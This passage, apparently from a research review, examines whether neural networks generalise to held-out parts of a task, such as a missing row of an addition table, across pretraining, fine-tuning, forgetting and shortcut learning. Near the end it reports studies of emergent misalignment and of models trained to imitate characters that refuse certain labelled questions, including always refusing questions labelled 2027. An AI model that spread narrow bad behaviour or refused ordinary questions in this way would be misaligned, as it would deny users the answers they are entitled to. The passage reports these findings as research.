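The symmetry and pattern-matching views also predict that the row survives, since nothing in the 90 sums rewards a wrong answer there. The row is better protected under the symmetry view, because training a network with built-in order symmetry on 3+7 also reinforces 7+3, leaving only 7+7 without support. A network that stored the row separately gets no such reinforcement.

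The shortcut view makes a different prediction, but only if the 90 sums contain a shortcut. Suppose the colours of the printed sums are random during pretraining, but each colour encodes the answer during further training. The network already gets every sum right, but it can still reduce its loss a little by relying on colour, so further training pushes it back towards relying on a shortcut.

The linear classifier of cows and camels shows how slow such a relapse can be. Let the animal's shape be worth 1 or −1 and the background 2 or −2, which makes the background the stronger signal. Suppose that pretraining with unrelated backgrounds has given shape a weight of 5 and background a weight of 0. Further training then uses only cows on grass and camels on sand. With small steps and the exponential loss, the score of a cow on sand after training time t is

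5 − 0.6 × [ln(e⁵ + 5t) − 5]

The score turns negative at about t = 123,000, and the classifier then misclassifies the cow as a camel. Pretraining took only until about t = 147 to reach the weight of 5. A classifier that starts from zero on the same restricted data gets cows on sand wrong from the first step. So if a pretrained network resists a shortcut during brief fine-tuning, that is weak evidence against the shortcut view.

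Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a version of this prediction. They argue that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data but does not correct biases within those data. Suppose 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The photos still include every combination of animal and setting, so in their theory the fine-tuning data alone determine how the final classifier treats each combination, regardless of its starting weights.

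### Ordinary forgetting

A network can also get worse on the missing row for a reason unrelated to the four views. Further training changes weights that earlier answers depend on, so those answers can get worse even if the new data do not favour other answers. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

In the classic demonstration, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network in 1989 on sums that include a 1, then on sums that include a 2, as Ruiz-Garcia (2021) recounts in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*. The second round of training erased what the network had learned in the first. This was not a relapse to a shortcut, because nothing about 2+5 favors a wrong answer to 1+5.

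Ruiz-Garcia suggests that such forgetting happens because the network has memorised examples, and that a network that had learned the real algorithm would improve on old sums as it trained on new ones. To test this, he built a network that applies the same 16 adjustable numbers to every column of a binary sum. Training on the twos improved its answers to the ones. Two of the 16 numbers never converged. They matter only when a column contains two 1s and a carried 1, as in 3+3, and no sum in either set has such a column.

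The experiment shows that a network confined to a column rule need not forget. But this network had no room to store individual sums, so the result doesn't establish that every network that forgets had only memorised. The learner with separate values for each place has learned much more than a list, and it can still forget the row. With Wang and colleagues' learning rate and weight penalty, each training step shrinks an unused weight by one part in 100,000. No training sum would restore the first-place value of 7, so after roughly 7,000 steps all ten answers in the row would round to one too low.

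According to the theory in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning overwrites features that overlap with the new data and spares specialised features that the new data never involve. In the addition table, weights attached only to a 7 in first place would be fairly safe (apart from any weight penalty), but later layers that handle every sum would be at risk of being overwritten.

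Researchers need a shuffled-colour control to separate forgetting from relapse. They make two copies of the pretrained network and train both on the same 90 sums for the same number of steps. The colours encode the answers for the first copy but are shuffled for the second, so that they no longer predict the answers. Both copies can forget, but only the first can adopt a shortcut, so any extra loss of accuracy it shows on the missing row measures the relapse. If that row is printed in random colours, the errors provide a further check, because a relapsed network should tend to give the answers that the colours indicate.

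Preventing forgetting altogether is harder in this case. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that including as little as 1% pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix protects a language model from forgetting without hurting its performance on the new task. In the addition table, however, replaying even one sum from the missing row would restore the first-place value of 7 and remove the gap from the test, so any replayed material has to come from outside that row.

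### A symbol taught in one place

Question C uses a new symbol, K, which stands for six. Researchers train the network on the ten sums from 0+K = 6 to 9+K = 15 while continuing to train it on the original table, then test it on K+0 to K+9.

The evidence view alone makes no prediction here, because the teaching sums determine what K does in second place but leave its first-place value open. Aaronson and colleagues cannot guarantee success either, since K never occurs in first place. They note that the outcome in such cases depends on which rules a learner favours by default.

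Training on the full table first could change the result, because each of the ten digits has the same value in both places. A learner that can treat this as a general rule, rather than ten coincidences, has good reason to apply it to K. If the network can do this, the evidence view predicts that it will succeed. The evidence view also predicts that the network's answer will depend on the pretraining data. If the network had trained on a + 2b instead, so that every digit counted double in second place, it should conclude that K counts half as much in first place as in second.

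The symmetry view predicts that the network will fail unless it has order symmetry or describes K the same way in both places. In a network with separate inputs for each place, neither pretraining nor teaching trains the weights for a first-place K. Similarly, training on nine complete classes of rotated digits did not help the network with the tenth.

Perin and Deny cite theoretical work showing that when training data contain every transformed version of every example, the average of many networks trained on those data respects the symmetry even on inputs outside the training set. The full addition table meets this condition because it contains every sum in both orders. But once researchers teach K in second place only, the data no longer meet the condition and the result does not apply.

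Pattern matching also fails on C. K and 6 give the same answers in all ten second-place contexts, so a learner can swap them there. But Chang and colleagues define this equivalence separately for each position. K has no first-place contexts, so K+3 is outside the coverage however strong the second-place evidence is. To succeed, the network would need one of the two other mechanisms they describe, either using the fact that order does not matter or applying one shared operation in both places.

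Wang and colleagues found that the information a transformer stores is tied to particular layers. A transformer could still succeed on C, since it can look up both symbols of a sum in the same layers.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that networks could not use facts about invented people to answer two-step questions if those people had appeared only in single facts during pretraining. They take this to mean that the networks had learned associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Forgetting is a confound here too. In one condition, the networks recalled only 40% of the single facts about these people, so their wrong two-step answers are weak evidence about whether they had learned a reusable method. In another condition, they recalled 97% of the single facts and still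 failed the two-step questions.

The shortcut view predicts nothing about C unless someone identifies a feature that works when K is in the second position but misleads the network when K is in the first.

### Changing 90 answers by one

In question D, further training raises the answer by one for all 90 sums outside the missing row, so 3+4 = 7 becomes 3+4 = 8. The network never trains on 7+3, which is in the missing row, during this stage. If it now answers 11, the change has carried over to that row, whereas an answer of 10 means it has not.

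The result depends on how much of the calculation the row shares with the rest of the table. For simple learners, this can be worked out exactly. The figures below assume each learner starts with the correct values and trains by gradient descent on squared error, with no weight penalty.

| Learner | Change in the ten untouched answers |
|---|---|
| Plain lookup table | 0 |
| Lookup table plus the order principle | +1 for nine sums, 0 for 7+7 |
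| Separate values for each place | +0.47 |
| Separate values plus one constant added to every sum | +0.91 |
| One value per digit, used in both places | +1 |

The third learner splits the increase between its first-place and second-place values. The missing row receives only the second-place share, which is too small to change its answers after rounding. If a single constant is added to the design, the answers do change, because most of the increase then goes into that constant, which every sum uses. A network without one value per digit can therefore pass D just because it has a common output stage.

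The evidence view makes no definite prediction for D. "Add one to everything" and "add one except when the first digit is 7" fit the new data equally well, and the network once saw direct evidence for the old answers in the 7 row. If the learner prefers one rule for the whole table, the answers in that row should change. The shortcut view also needs an added assumption, for example that a uniform increase is the easiest change to learn.

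The symmetry view predicts that, in a network without order symmetry, the row's answers change only to the extent that its sums resemble the ones that changed, as in the third learner. The pattern-matching view predicts that the row's answers stay the same unless a shared operation produces all the answers. No two first digits ever give the same answer in the same context, so a learner has no equivalent fragments to swap.

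The closest published experiment is by Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe. They then fine-tuned the models on some places and tested whether the new labels carried over to others. They distinguish "active" facts, which support such learning, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not build on. They found that how easily a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal state predicted success better than recall did. Success on A therefore does not show whether a model will succeed on D. Their test is less demanding than D, though, because the new labels belong to a fictional setting and do not replace the old answers.

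*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical condition for a similar kind of transfer. Fine-tuning can make facts accessible without revisiting each one if its examples cover enough of the forms in which pretraining stored the facts. By analogy, if a network stored its sums by first digit, fine-tuning on the other rows would not transfer to the row for 7.

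### The predictions compared

The predictions in the table below are derived from each view's assumptions, not taken from published work. Cohen-Wang and colleagues come closest to stating the entries for B, and Chang and colleagues come closest to stating the pattern-matching entry for C. For A to C, "yes" means that the network answers correctly; for D, it means that the untouched answers change.

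| View | A: full table | B: after training on the 90 | C: new symbol in first place | D: untouched answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Yes | Yes, if training stays near a rule that already fits | No verdict; yes if the learner takes the full table to show that symbols mean the same in both places | No verdict; yes if the learner prefers one rule for the whole table |
| Missing symmetry | Yes | Yes, barring forgetting | No, unless the network has order symmetry or a common description of the symbol | Only as far as the sums resemble the changed ones; at least nine of ten with order symmetry |
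| Pattern matching without reuse | Yes | Yes, barring forgetting | No, unless both places use the same stored value or the network uses order | No, unless a shared operation produces all the answers |
| Shortcut | Yes | No relapse predicted on the plain table; with a shortcut in the 90 sums, training rewards one | No verdict | No verdict |

If a network fails on the missing row when trained from scratch but passes C after pretraining on the full data, its design does not prevent reuse. Pretraining must have supplied a bias that the restricted data did not. If it fails C even after pretraining, defenders of the evidence view have to explain why ten digits that all behave alike in both places were not enough evidence.

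The symmetry and pattern-matching views make such similar predictions about C that separating their remedies requires another sum, K+K. Order symmetry lets a network get from 3+K to K+3, but it helps no more with K+K than it did with 7+7. A network that works out one value for K and uses it in both places will answer 12.

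## Controlled experiments with pretrained models

Few experimenters have pretrained a network on a complete dataset and then removed part of the data. Most use models that others pretrained on large collections of text or photographs, so they can't tell exactly which inputs the pretraining data included. Their studies test looser forms of questions A to D. The strict forms of B, C and D, with a full addition table and a missing row, appear to be untested.

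### When the pretraining data include the target task

A network that gets every training answer right trivially passes question A, but large pretrained models usually make some errors even on their own training data. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) study this case in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* by comparing two networks. One trains only on the target task, with ample data. The other pretrains on a mixture of tasks that includes the target, then trains only a new last layer on the target. They argue that the second network can remain worse than the first no matter how much pretraining data it gets.

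One proposed explanation is that gradient training has a sparsity bias. It keeps features that reduce the training error and prunes those that don't. Once a network has one useful feature, a second that carries much of the same information hardly reduces the error further, so the network may never learn it, even though a later task may need it.

Suppose a network can extract only two features, x and y, and must separate positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line can do this. Each of four tasks leaves out a different point, and a straight line can separate the positive and negative examples that remain. On a mixture of these tasks, the best line misclassifies only the rarest point. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive if x is above ½" classifies the other three correctly without y, so the network drops y.

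A new last layer is now trained on the task that leaves out (0, −1). Half of this task's examples lie at (0, 1) and a quarter at each positive point. The task would be easy with y. With x alone, the negative examples have the value 0 and the positive ones have 1 and −1, so no threshold separates the two classes. The new layer can therefore get at most 75% right, even though the pretraining mixture contained all of these points.

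The example depends on restricting what the network can compute, because a network that could compute the size of x without its sign would classify all four points correctly. Yang and colleagues also accept that training to zero error on the whole mixture would make a network learn every feature, which would make transfer trivial. Their mechanism therefore doesn't apply to a network that has learned all 100 sums.

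Much of their evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues used images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture, and found that retraining a network's last layer did not fully recover the harder feature. With pictures of clothing, the retrained network scored 94%, compared with 97% for a network trained on balanced data from the start. With photographs of vehicles, the scores were 81% and 90%.

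Yang and colleagues' own experiment shows that separate training runs keep different features. They trained five image networks on the same ImageNet photographs for 80,000 steps each, with different random seeds, then joined the networks' features and compared this ensemble with one network trained for 450,000 steps. On ImageNet, the ensemble scored 77.8% and the single network 78.4%. After both received a new last layer for photographs of plant and animal species, the ensemble scored 46.2% and the single network 33.7%. Size alone doesn't explain such gains. In an earlier comparison, four joined networks scored 46.6% on the species photographs, while one network of the same total size scored 37.3%.

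The species photographs were not in the pretraining data, though, so this experiment shows that features were lost, not that the network does poorly on a task included in pretraining. All these comparisons also retrain only the last layer. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the whole network changes its weights so little that the result is much the same, but this is less plausible when fine-tuning is long. They do establish that covering the gap in the pretraining data may not be enough if the network still makes errors there. That fits the shortcut view best, because a feature that already handles most examples prevents the network from learning another.

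### Training on half of the classes

Question B is whether a network keeps its answers in a region that further training leaves out. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran a closely related test in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*. They took networks that could already recognise many classes of object in photographs and fine-tuned them on sketches or artistic renditions of half the classes. They then tested the networks on sketches and renditions of all the classes.

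Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the classes it included from 23.5% to 81.3%, but lowered accuracy on the classes absent from it from 23.8% to 3.5%. The result was similar on a second dataset, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in different visual styles. Fine-tuning on 30 of the classes in a new style lowered accuracy on the other 35 from 65.5% to 22.4%.

The networks had forgotten very little, although the result looks like catastrophic forgetting. When Mai and colleagues restricted the networks' choices to the absent classes, accuracy rose early in fine-tuning and then held steady. They also tried a classifier that skips the last layer and compares an image's internal features with the average features of each class. On the sketches and renditions, its accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. Learning from sketches of some objects had evidently helped the networks recognize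 sketches of others.

The damage was in the scores that the classifier gives each class before picking the highest. An absent class is never the right answer during fine-tuning, so training lowers the scores of all absent classes by similar amounts. These classes stay in the same order relative to one another but score lower than the fine-tuned classes. Mai and colleagues corrected this by adding one constant to every absent class's score. To choose the constant without examples of those classes, they treated some of the fine-tuned classes as absent and looked for the value that balanced the two groups. On the sketches and renditions, accuracy on absent classes rose from 3.5% to 54.0%, while accuracy on the fine-tuned classes fell from 81.3% to 60.1%.

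The raw score on question B can therefore be badly misleading. The repair added no information about the absent classes, so the network still had the knowledge it needed, as the symmetry and pattern-matching views both predicted. The shortcut view also gets some support, since "never answer with an absent class" is right for every fine-tuning example. This shortcut wouldn't arise in the addition table, because every total from 7 to 16 also occurs outside the missing row.

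Improvements were smaller when the fine-tuned classes were all animals and the classes left out of fine-tuning included things like trucks. Some training methods that adapt their step size, such as Adam, did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was small.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using tasks generated by fixed procedures. Fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made the capabilities seem to have changed. After a few steps of training on a task that needed the old capability, the model used it again. Anyone who runs question B should therefore also measure how quickly a lost answer returns, ideally by training on related sums from outside the row.

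### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Pretraining seems to offer less protection when the fine-tuning data contain a misleading feature. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, the starting weights matter only in directions that the fine-tuning data don't cover. They also tested whether the same is true of large image networks.

They call a shift in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data, even if the proportions differ. A shift is out-of-support if some test inputs could not have, which makes it a gap in the sense used here. Networks trained from scratch fall close to a line that relates their ordinary accuracy to their accuracy under a given shift. They then measured each pretrained network's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy under the shift exceeds what that line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. Higher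 overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't increase effective robustness.

"Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You" tests pretrained networks on four altered versions of ImageNet. Two are in-support shifts. In one, each training photograph has a colour tint that tends to match its class, but tint is unrelated to class in the test images. In the other, class frequencies change between training and test. The two out-of-support shifts use random tints that never occurred in training and upside-down images. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness to the in-support shifts and a substantial amount to the out-of-support shifts. Varying the strength of the biases did not change this pattern.

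The results were similar for natural shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate sketches that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that couldn't, and did the same for artistic renditions. Pretraining helped much more with the images that looked unlike ImageNet. It hardly helped with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs. Of 55 pretrained networks, including one with a billion parameters pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, the best gained only 1.8 percentage points. Pretraining helped little even with the less familiar half of ImageNet-V2, perhaps because its photographs are harder rather than unfamiliar.

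These results match the prediction that pretraining on the full data protects against gaps in later training data but does not stop that training from rewarding a shortcut. However, the experiments did not control what the networks saw during pretraining, so a network that handles upside-down photographs may have extrapolated or may have already seen many of them.

If pretraining enables extrapolation, the fine-tuning data can be small and narrow as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on portraits labelled by hair colour. In the full collection, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut to predict hair colour. The researchers picked photographs of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, which left hair colour as the main difference between the two classes. Fine-tuning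 on 64 of these images made a pretrained network more robust than fine-tuning on the whole collection. The pretrained network also generalized to men better than networks trained from scratch, which needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy.

They also combined pretraining with Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer method and tested the combination on satellite images from later years and from regions with few training examples. The two methods corrected largely different errors, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either method corrected alone. One would expect this result if failures to extrapolate and failures from bias have different causes.

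### Knowing a feature and preferring it

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that pretraining can change which of two rules a network picks. The researchers pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa, each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They also used the published version, which had been trained on about 30 billion.

Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20 yes-or-no tasks. In each task's training sentences, a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the answer perfectly. For example, every "yes" sentence might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also have "the" before "a". The test sentences separated the two features, which showed which rule the model had adopted. They scored each model from −1, if it always followed the surface feature, to 1, if it always followed the grammatical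 one.

A model can't prefer a feature it can't detect, so Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on each feature alone. Most models did almost perfectly, even with little pretraining. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words handled poorly, and the researchers left those cases out of the comparison.

When grammar and a surface feature both predicted the answers, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words often relied on grammar, and even it used the surface feature much of the time. It was also the only model that, without help, usually relied on grammar when the surface feature was the presence of the word "the". The kind of surface feature also mattered, as most models made little use of sentence length but relied far more on capitalisation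 than on grammar.

This is good evidence that pretraining can give a model a preference among features as well as the features themselves, and that learning the preference takes far more data. It supports the evidence view's claim that earlier data can determine which rule a model learns when several fit the later data equally well. It also supports the shortcut view, because the models with less pretraining could detect the right feature but still used the wrong one. The amount of data may not be the only cause, since the published model was also trained on more varied text and was as large as any of the others.

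The result is compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' later finding that pretraining doesn't correct bias, though the two appear to conflict. In Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, the two features never disagreed during fine-tuning, so every test sentence had a combination of features that was absent from the fine-tuning data. This is an out-of-support shift, where, under the theorem, the starting weights can matter.

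A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the fine-tuning sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and models pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. Fine-tuning now included every combination of features, so by the theorem's logic the amount of pretraining should no longer have mattered.

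The likely reason is that the theorem describes a linear classifier at the end of training, while these models made five passes through data with only a handful of counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Tu and colleagues (2020), who argued that pretrained language models resist misleading correlations by generalising better from the few counterexamples. The rule that pretraining doesn't help with bias is therefore too strong when counterexamples exist but are scarce.

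### Pretrained and fresh networks as the data grow

If pretraining gave a network a general ability to recombine what it knows, the systematicity gap should shrink once the network has also trained on plenty of task data. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, tested this with questions about pictures of coloured blocks. They made 29 training sets, each leaving out one combination of two attributes, such as "rubber" and "cylinder", from both the pictures and the questions. They fine-tuned a pretrained LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, and trained another from scratch, each on up to 560,000 questions.

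With more examples of the same kind, accuracy generally rose on both the missing pair and the familiar pairs, but the difference between them levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points.

The variety of combinations mattered much more. When the missing pair came from the six combinations of two materials and three shapes, the difference settled at 7 to 14 points. With 16 or more combinations, as for materials and colours, it was usually close to zero. This could be because colours are easier to recombine, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also used only shapes and colours and varied how many of the 24 combinations appeared in training. The difference was again larger with fewer combinations.

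This agrees with what Wold and colleagues found for verbs in SCAN, and it favours the evidence view over a fixed defect. It is less informative about question B. A pretrained network that had already learned about rubber cylinders, and retained that knowledge, should have had an advantage on them, but nobody checked whether the missing pairs occurred in its pretraining data. The version trained from scratch also got some benefit from pretraining, because both versions used the same pretrained object detector.

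### Pretraining on other languages, code and proteins

Pretraining can also help when its data contain almost nothing about the later task. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fine-tuned models on SCAN and COGS, both of which use English. The models had been pretrained on English, other languages, computer code or protein sequences. The models in the first five rows below share a network design with about 220 million parameters, and those in the last two use a smaller one.

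| Pretraining | SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | SCAN, average of seven tests | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| Mainly English text | 93.6% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 9.7% | 56.1% | 83.4% |
| Mainly programming languages | 5.2% | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Protein sequences | 0.0% | 32.5% | 16.1% |
| None (smaller design) | 2.9% | 59.4% | 62.7% |
| German-to-French translation (smaller design) | 62.7% | 70.6% | 83.4% |

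On average, pretraining on code helped about as much as pretraining on English. The content of the pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, since a network can't learn what "turn left twice" means from programs. But not all pretraining helps, since pretraining on proteins made both averages worse.

The "jump" column is the closest to question C, and its results are quite different. A model pretrained on English has seen "jump" used as a verb many times, so it isn't a new symbol for that model. Pretraining on code or the multilingual text gave only small gains. The translation model, which had trained only on German and French, learned "jump" from the bare command and still got 62.7% of the combinations right.

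Furrer and colleagues suggested in 2020 that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for each other. Orhan thinks the translation result casts doubt on this, because the model had no English words to compare. The model could still have learned a general tendency to treat words in the same slot alike, which would be close to the symmetry SCAN requires.

Some of the benefit of pretraining may have little to do with language. Large networks are hard to train from scratch on small datasets, and a version with 3 billion parameters averaged only 3.3% on SCAN without pretraining. Orhan cites Csordás and colleagues, who used simple changes, such as rescaling the numbers that represent each word, to greatly improve transformers trained from scratch. Pretrained weights may partly have a similar effect.

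The COGS scores also suggest a ceiling. Three of the benchmark's 21 tests use new sentence structures, and the other 18 use new words in familiar structures. A model that solved all 18 and none of the three would score 85.7%, and every model pretrained on language or code scored slightly below that. The averages can't confirm that the models failed on structure, but such failures would match the scores of zero Jabbar and colleagues found for phrases inside subjects.

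### New words in new positions

Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, come closer to question C. After a pretrained language model learned where a new noun can occur in one type of sentence, they tested whether it could infer where the noun belongs in a related type. For instance, a noun that can be the object of "spray" in an active sentence can also be its subject in a passive one.

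The models did well when pretraining had included both contexts with other nouns. They relied on the way their internal representations group words with similar meanings. They failed when the related contexts had not occurred in pretraining, even though the general relation between active and passive holds for any verb.

The symbol K in question C resembles the successful case, because the full addition table has other digits in both places. That case therefore suggests that a transformer with one description per symbol could pass, which is evidence against the prediction that a pattern matcher must fail. The unsuccessful case supports the pattern-matching view, because the models transferred between particular pairs of contexts but did not apply the general relation to new ones.

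Numbers may be harder for language models. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) reports that models lost much of their accuracy when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and that they sometimes violated the rule that the order of the numbers being added doesn't matter. However, the test replaced all the digits at once instead of teaching the models one new symbol in one place.

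### Changing some answers and testing the rest

Question D has no general answer, according to a theoretical argument in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). Many different settings of a language model's weights produce the same outputs on the edited examples, so fitting those examples can't guarantee that a change will spread beyond them. Whether it does depends on the model's state before the edit and on the editing method.

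Experiments have produced mixed results. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested language models on prompts containing a few sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 4+3=8, followed by a new sum to complete. Every model in the study followed the altered rule to some extent, so these models could evidently add and then apply a further step to the result. However, the examples were in the prompt, so no weights changed.

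*MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5 7B to work out altered rules of arithmetic. Accuracy improved much less on test problems than on training problems, and for two kinds of alteration test accuracy fell by 21.4% and 14.3%. The paper concludes that the model had memorised superficial patterns. However, it compared the model with a separately tuned version of Qwen, which may account for part of the decline.

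Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can unintentionally make it behave badly elsewhere too, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reproduces this general pattern in small models trained from scratch on artificial data. This design suits the questions here because the experimenters control both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

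The nearest match to question D is a toolkit without published results. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first fine-tunes a small language model on all 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9. It then trains copies of the model on 57 of the sums with a constant added to every answer, and tests them on the other 24. A control group gets a random amount added to each answer instead, so no rule connects its answers. A harder version adds 18 when the first digit is at least as large as the second and 9 when it is smaller, so the model can't succeed by adding one constant to the sums it has already learned.

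The manual reports no outcomes, and its design would need a change to test a gap. It chooses the 24 sums at random, so almost every digit still appears in both places among the other 57. A learner with separate values for each place would therefore shift all 24 answers by the full amount, just as a learner with one value per digit would. In the missing-row version, the learner with separate values shifted its answers by less than half that amount, so holding out all nine sums that start with 7 would tell the two apart.

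### Changing which behaviour a model expresses

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) describe how a model may already contain several complete behaviours, and training may only change which one it expresses. This explanation would fit either outcome of question D, so the outcome may not show whether the untouched answers share an operation with the others.

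Experimenters fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters on multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Each reply began with the character's name, so the experimenters could see which behaviour was active. After this fine-tuning, the model replied as either character about half the time.

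They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. When the experimenters trained on B instead, the model came to reply as Bob, and its accuracy on A collapsed.

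A simple model explains the takeover. Suppose the behaviours themselves stay fixed and training adjusts only a score for each, with higher scores giving a behaviour a larger share of the replies. Each score then changes at the rate

share of the behaviour × (its average reward − average reward of the whole mixture)

Behaviours that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. Among those that tie for the highest reward, the one that was most common at the start becomes more common relative to the others, even though its reward is no higher.

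The second result bears on question D. "Add one to every sum" and "add one unless the first digit is 7" receive the same reward on the 90 altered sums. If a pretrained network already contained both behaviours, its answers in the untouched row would depend on which had the larger share at the start. In that case, answering 10 to 7+3 would not show that the network stores the row separately, and answering 11 would not show that training had altered a shared operation.

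Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, with 20 behaviours instead of two, and with labels that named years. In the experiment with years, they trained the model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. It learned to answer each set in turn but always refused questions labelled 2027, because refusing them was part of every behaviour it had learned to imitate.

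They describe these constructions as artificial and don't claim that ordinary models work this way. Question D would also normally use supervised training on correct answers, not rewards. But before the 90 answers change, an experimenter can check for the problem by testing whether a few examples in the prompt already make the network add one to sums in the missing row.

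## Language models trained on most available text

Large language models are the closest real case of full-data pretraining. Developers first train them to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, including much of the public internet, and then train them more narrowly. If an experimenter leaves a region out of the later training, the pretraining data probably included it in some form.

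An experimenter who withholds ten sums from an addition table can list them, but nobody can say with confidence what a language model's training text leaves out. Most developers keep their training data private, and searching published data for an exact sentence misses paraphrases and translations. A model that solves a supposedly new problem may therefore have applied a general rule or recalled the answer. If it fails, the cause may be a flawed algorithm or an unknown gap in the training data.

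### Test words that the model already knew

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured how much earlier exposure to the test words matters in COGS, a test in which models convert English sentences into logical forms. The COGS training data contain "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as part of the subject, and the test sentences use it as an object. This is a fair test only if the word appears nowhere else in the model's training data. T5 had been trained on a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. Kim and colleagues compare this to a 1958 experiment in which children were told about one "wug", a made-up word, and had to give the plural. With a real word such as "slug", a child could have remembered the plural.

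Kim and colleagues replaced the held-out words with substitutes that could not have appeared in T5's pretraining text. Some were invented strings such as "bahufowu", which T5 splits into pieces already in its vocabulary. Others were new tokens. T5 represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors for the new tokens started either at random values or at the average of the existing ones. They then fine-tuned T5 until it made no errors on the training sentences containing these words.

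| Form of the held-out words | Accuracy in familiar contexts | Accuracy in new contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens, random vectors | 79% | 37% |
| New tokens, average vectors | 38% | 7% |

On the full benchmark, which also tests new sentence structures, accuracy fell from 83% to 64–69% with invented strings and to 6–32% with new tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. The table supports this most clearly for the new tokens. With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new contexts than in familiar ones, so its losses came from the unfamiliar words themselves rather than from the change of context.

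The test with new tokens resembles question C, in which a network learns a symbol in one place and meets it in another. T5's pretraining text contained an enormous number of nouns used as both subjects and objects, yet T5 often failed to extend this pattern to a new token that had appeared in only one role. More pretraining did not reliably help. On the full benchmark with new tokens, a small T5 scored 75% with no pretraining, 79% after pretraining on 100 million tokens, and 28% after full pretraining. Perhaps pretraining fits the later layers to the vectors of known words, and a new token's vector never takes the same form. This would resemble the case of the looped transformers that received a familiar person in an unfamiliar form.

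Later work has found the same problem in other tests. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the substitution test and found that pretrained models lost much of their accuracy when the words changed, while models without pretraining did not. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied models that match images with captions. Accuracy fell steadily from combinations fully covered by the training data to combinations missing from it.

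Exposure to the test words cannot explain all the benefits of pretraining, because Orhan's German-to-French translation model also did well on COGS. Exposure also does not guarantee success. Ordinary English is full of subjects like "the cake on the plate", but *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites results in which language models scored near 90% on new words in COGS and near 0% on new structures. Jabbar and colleagues argue that such differences reflect deep properties of the tasks.

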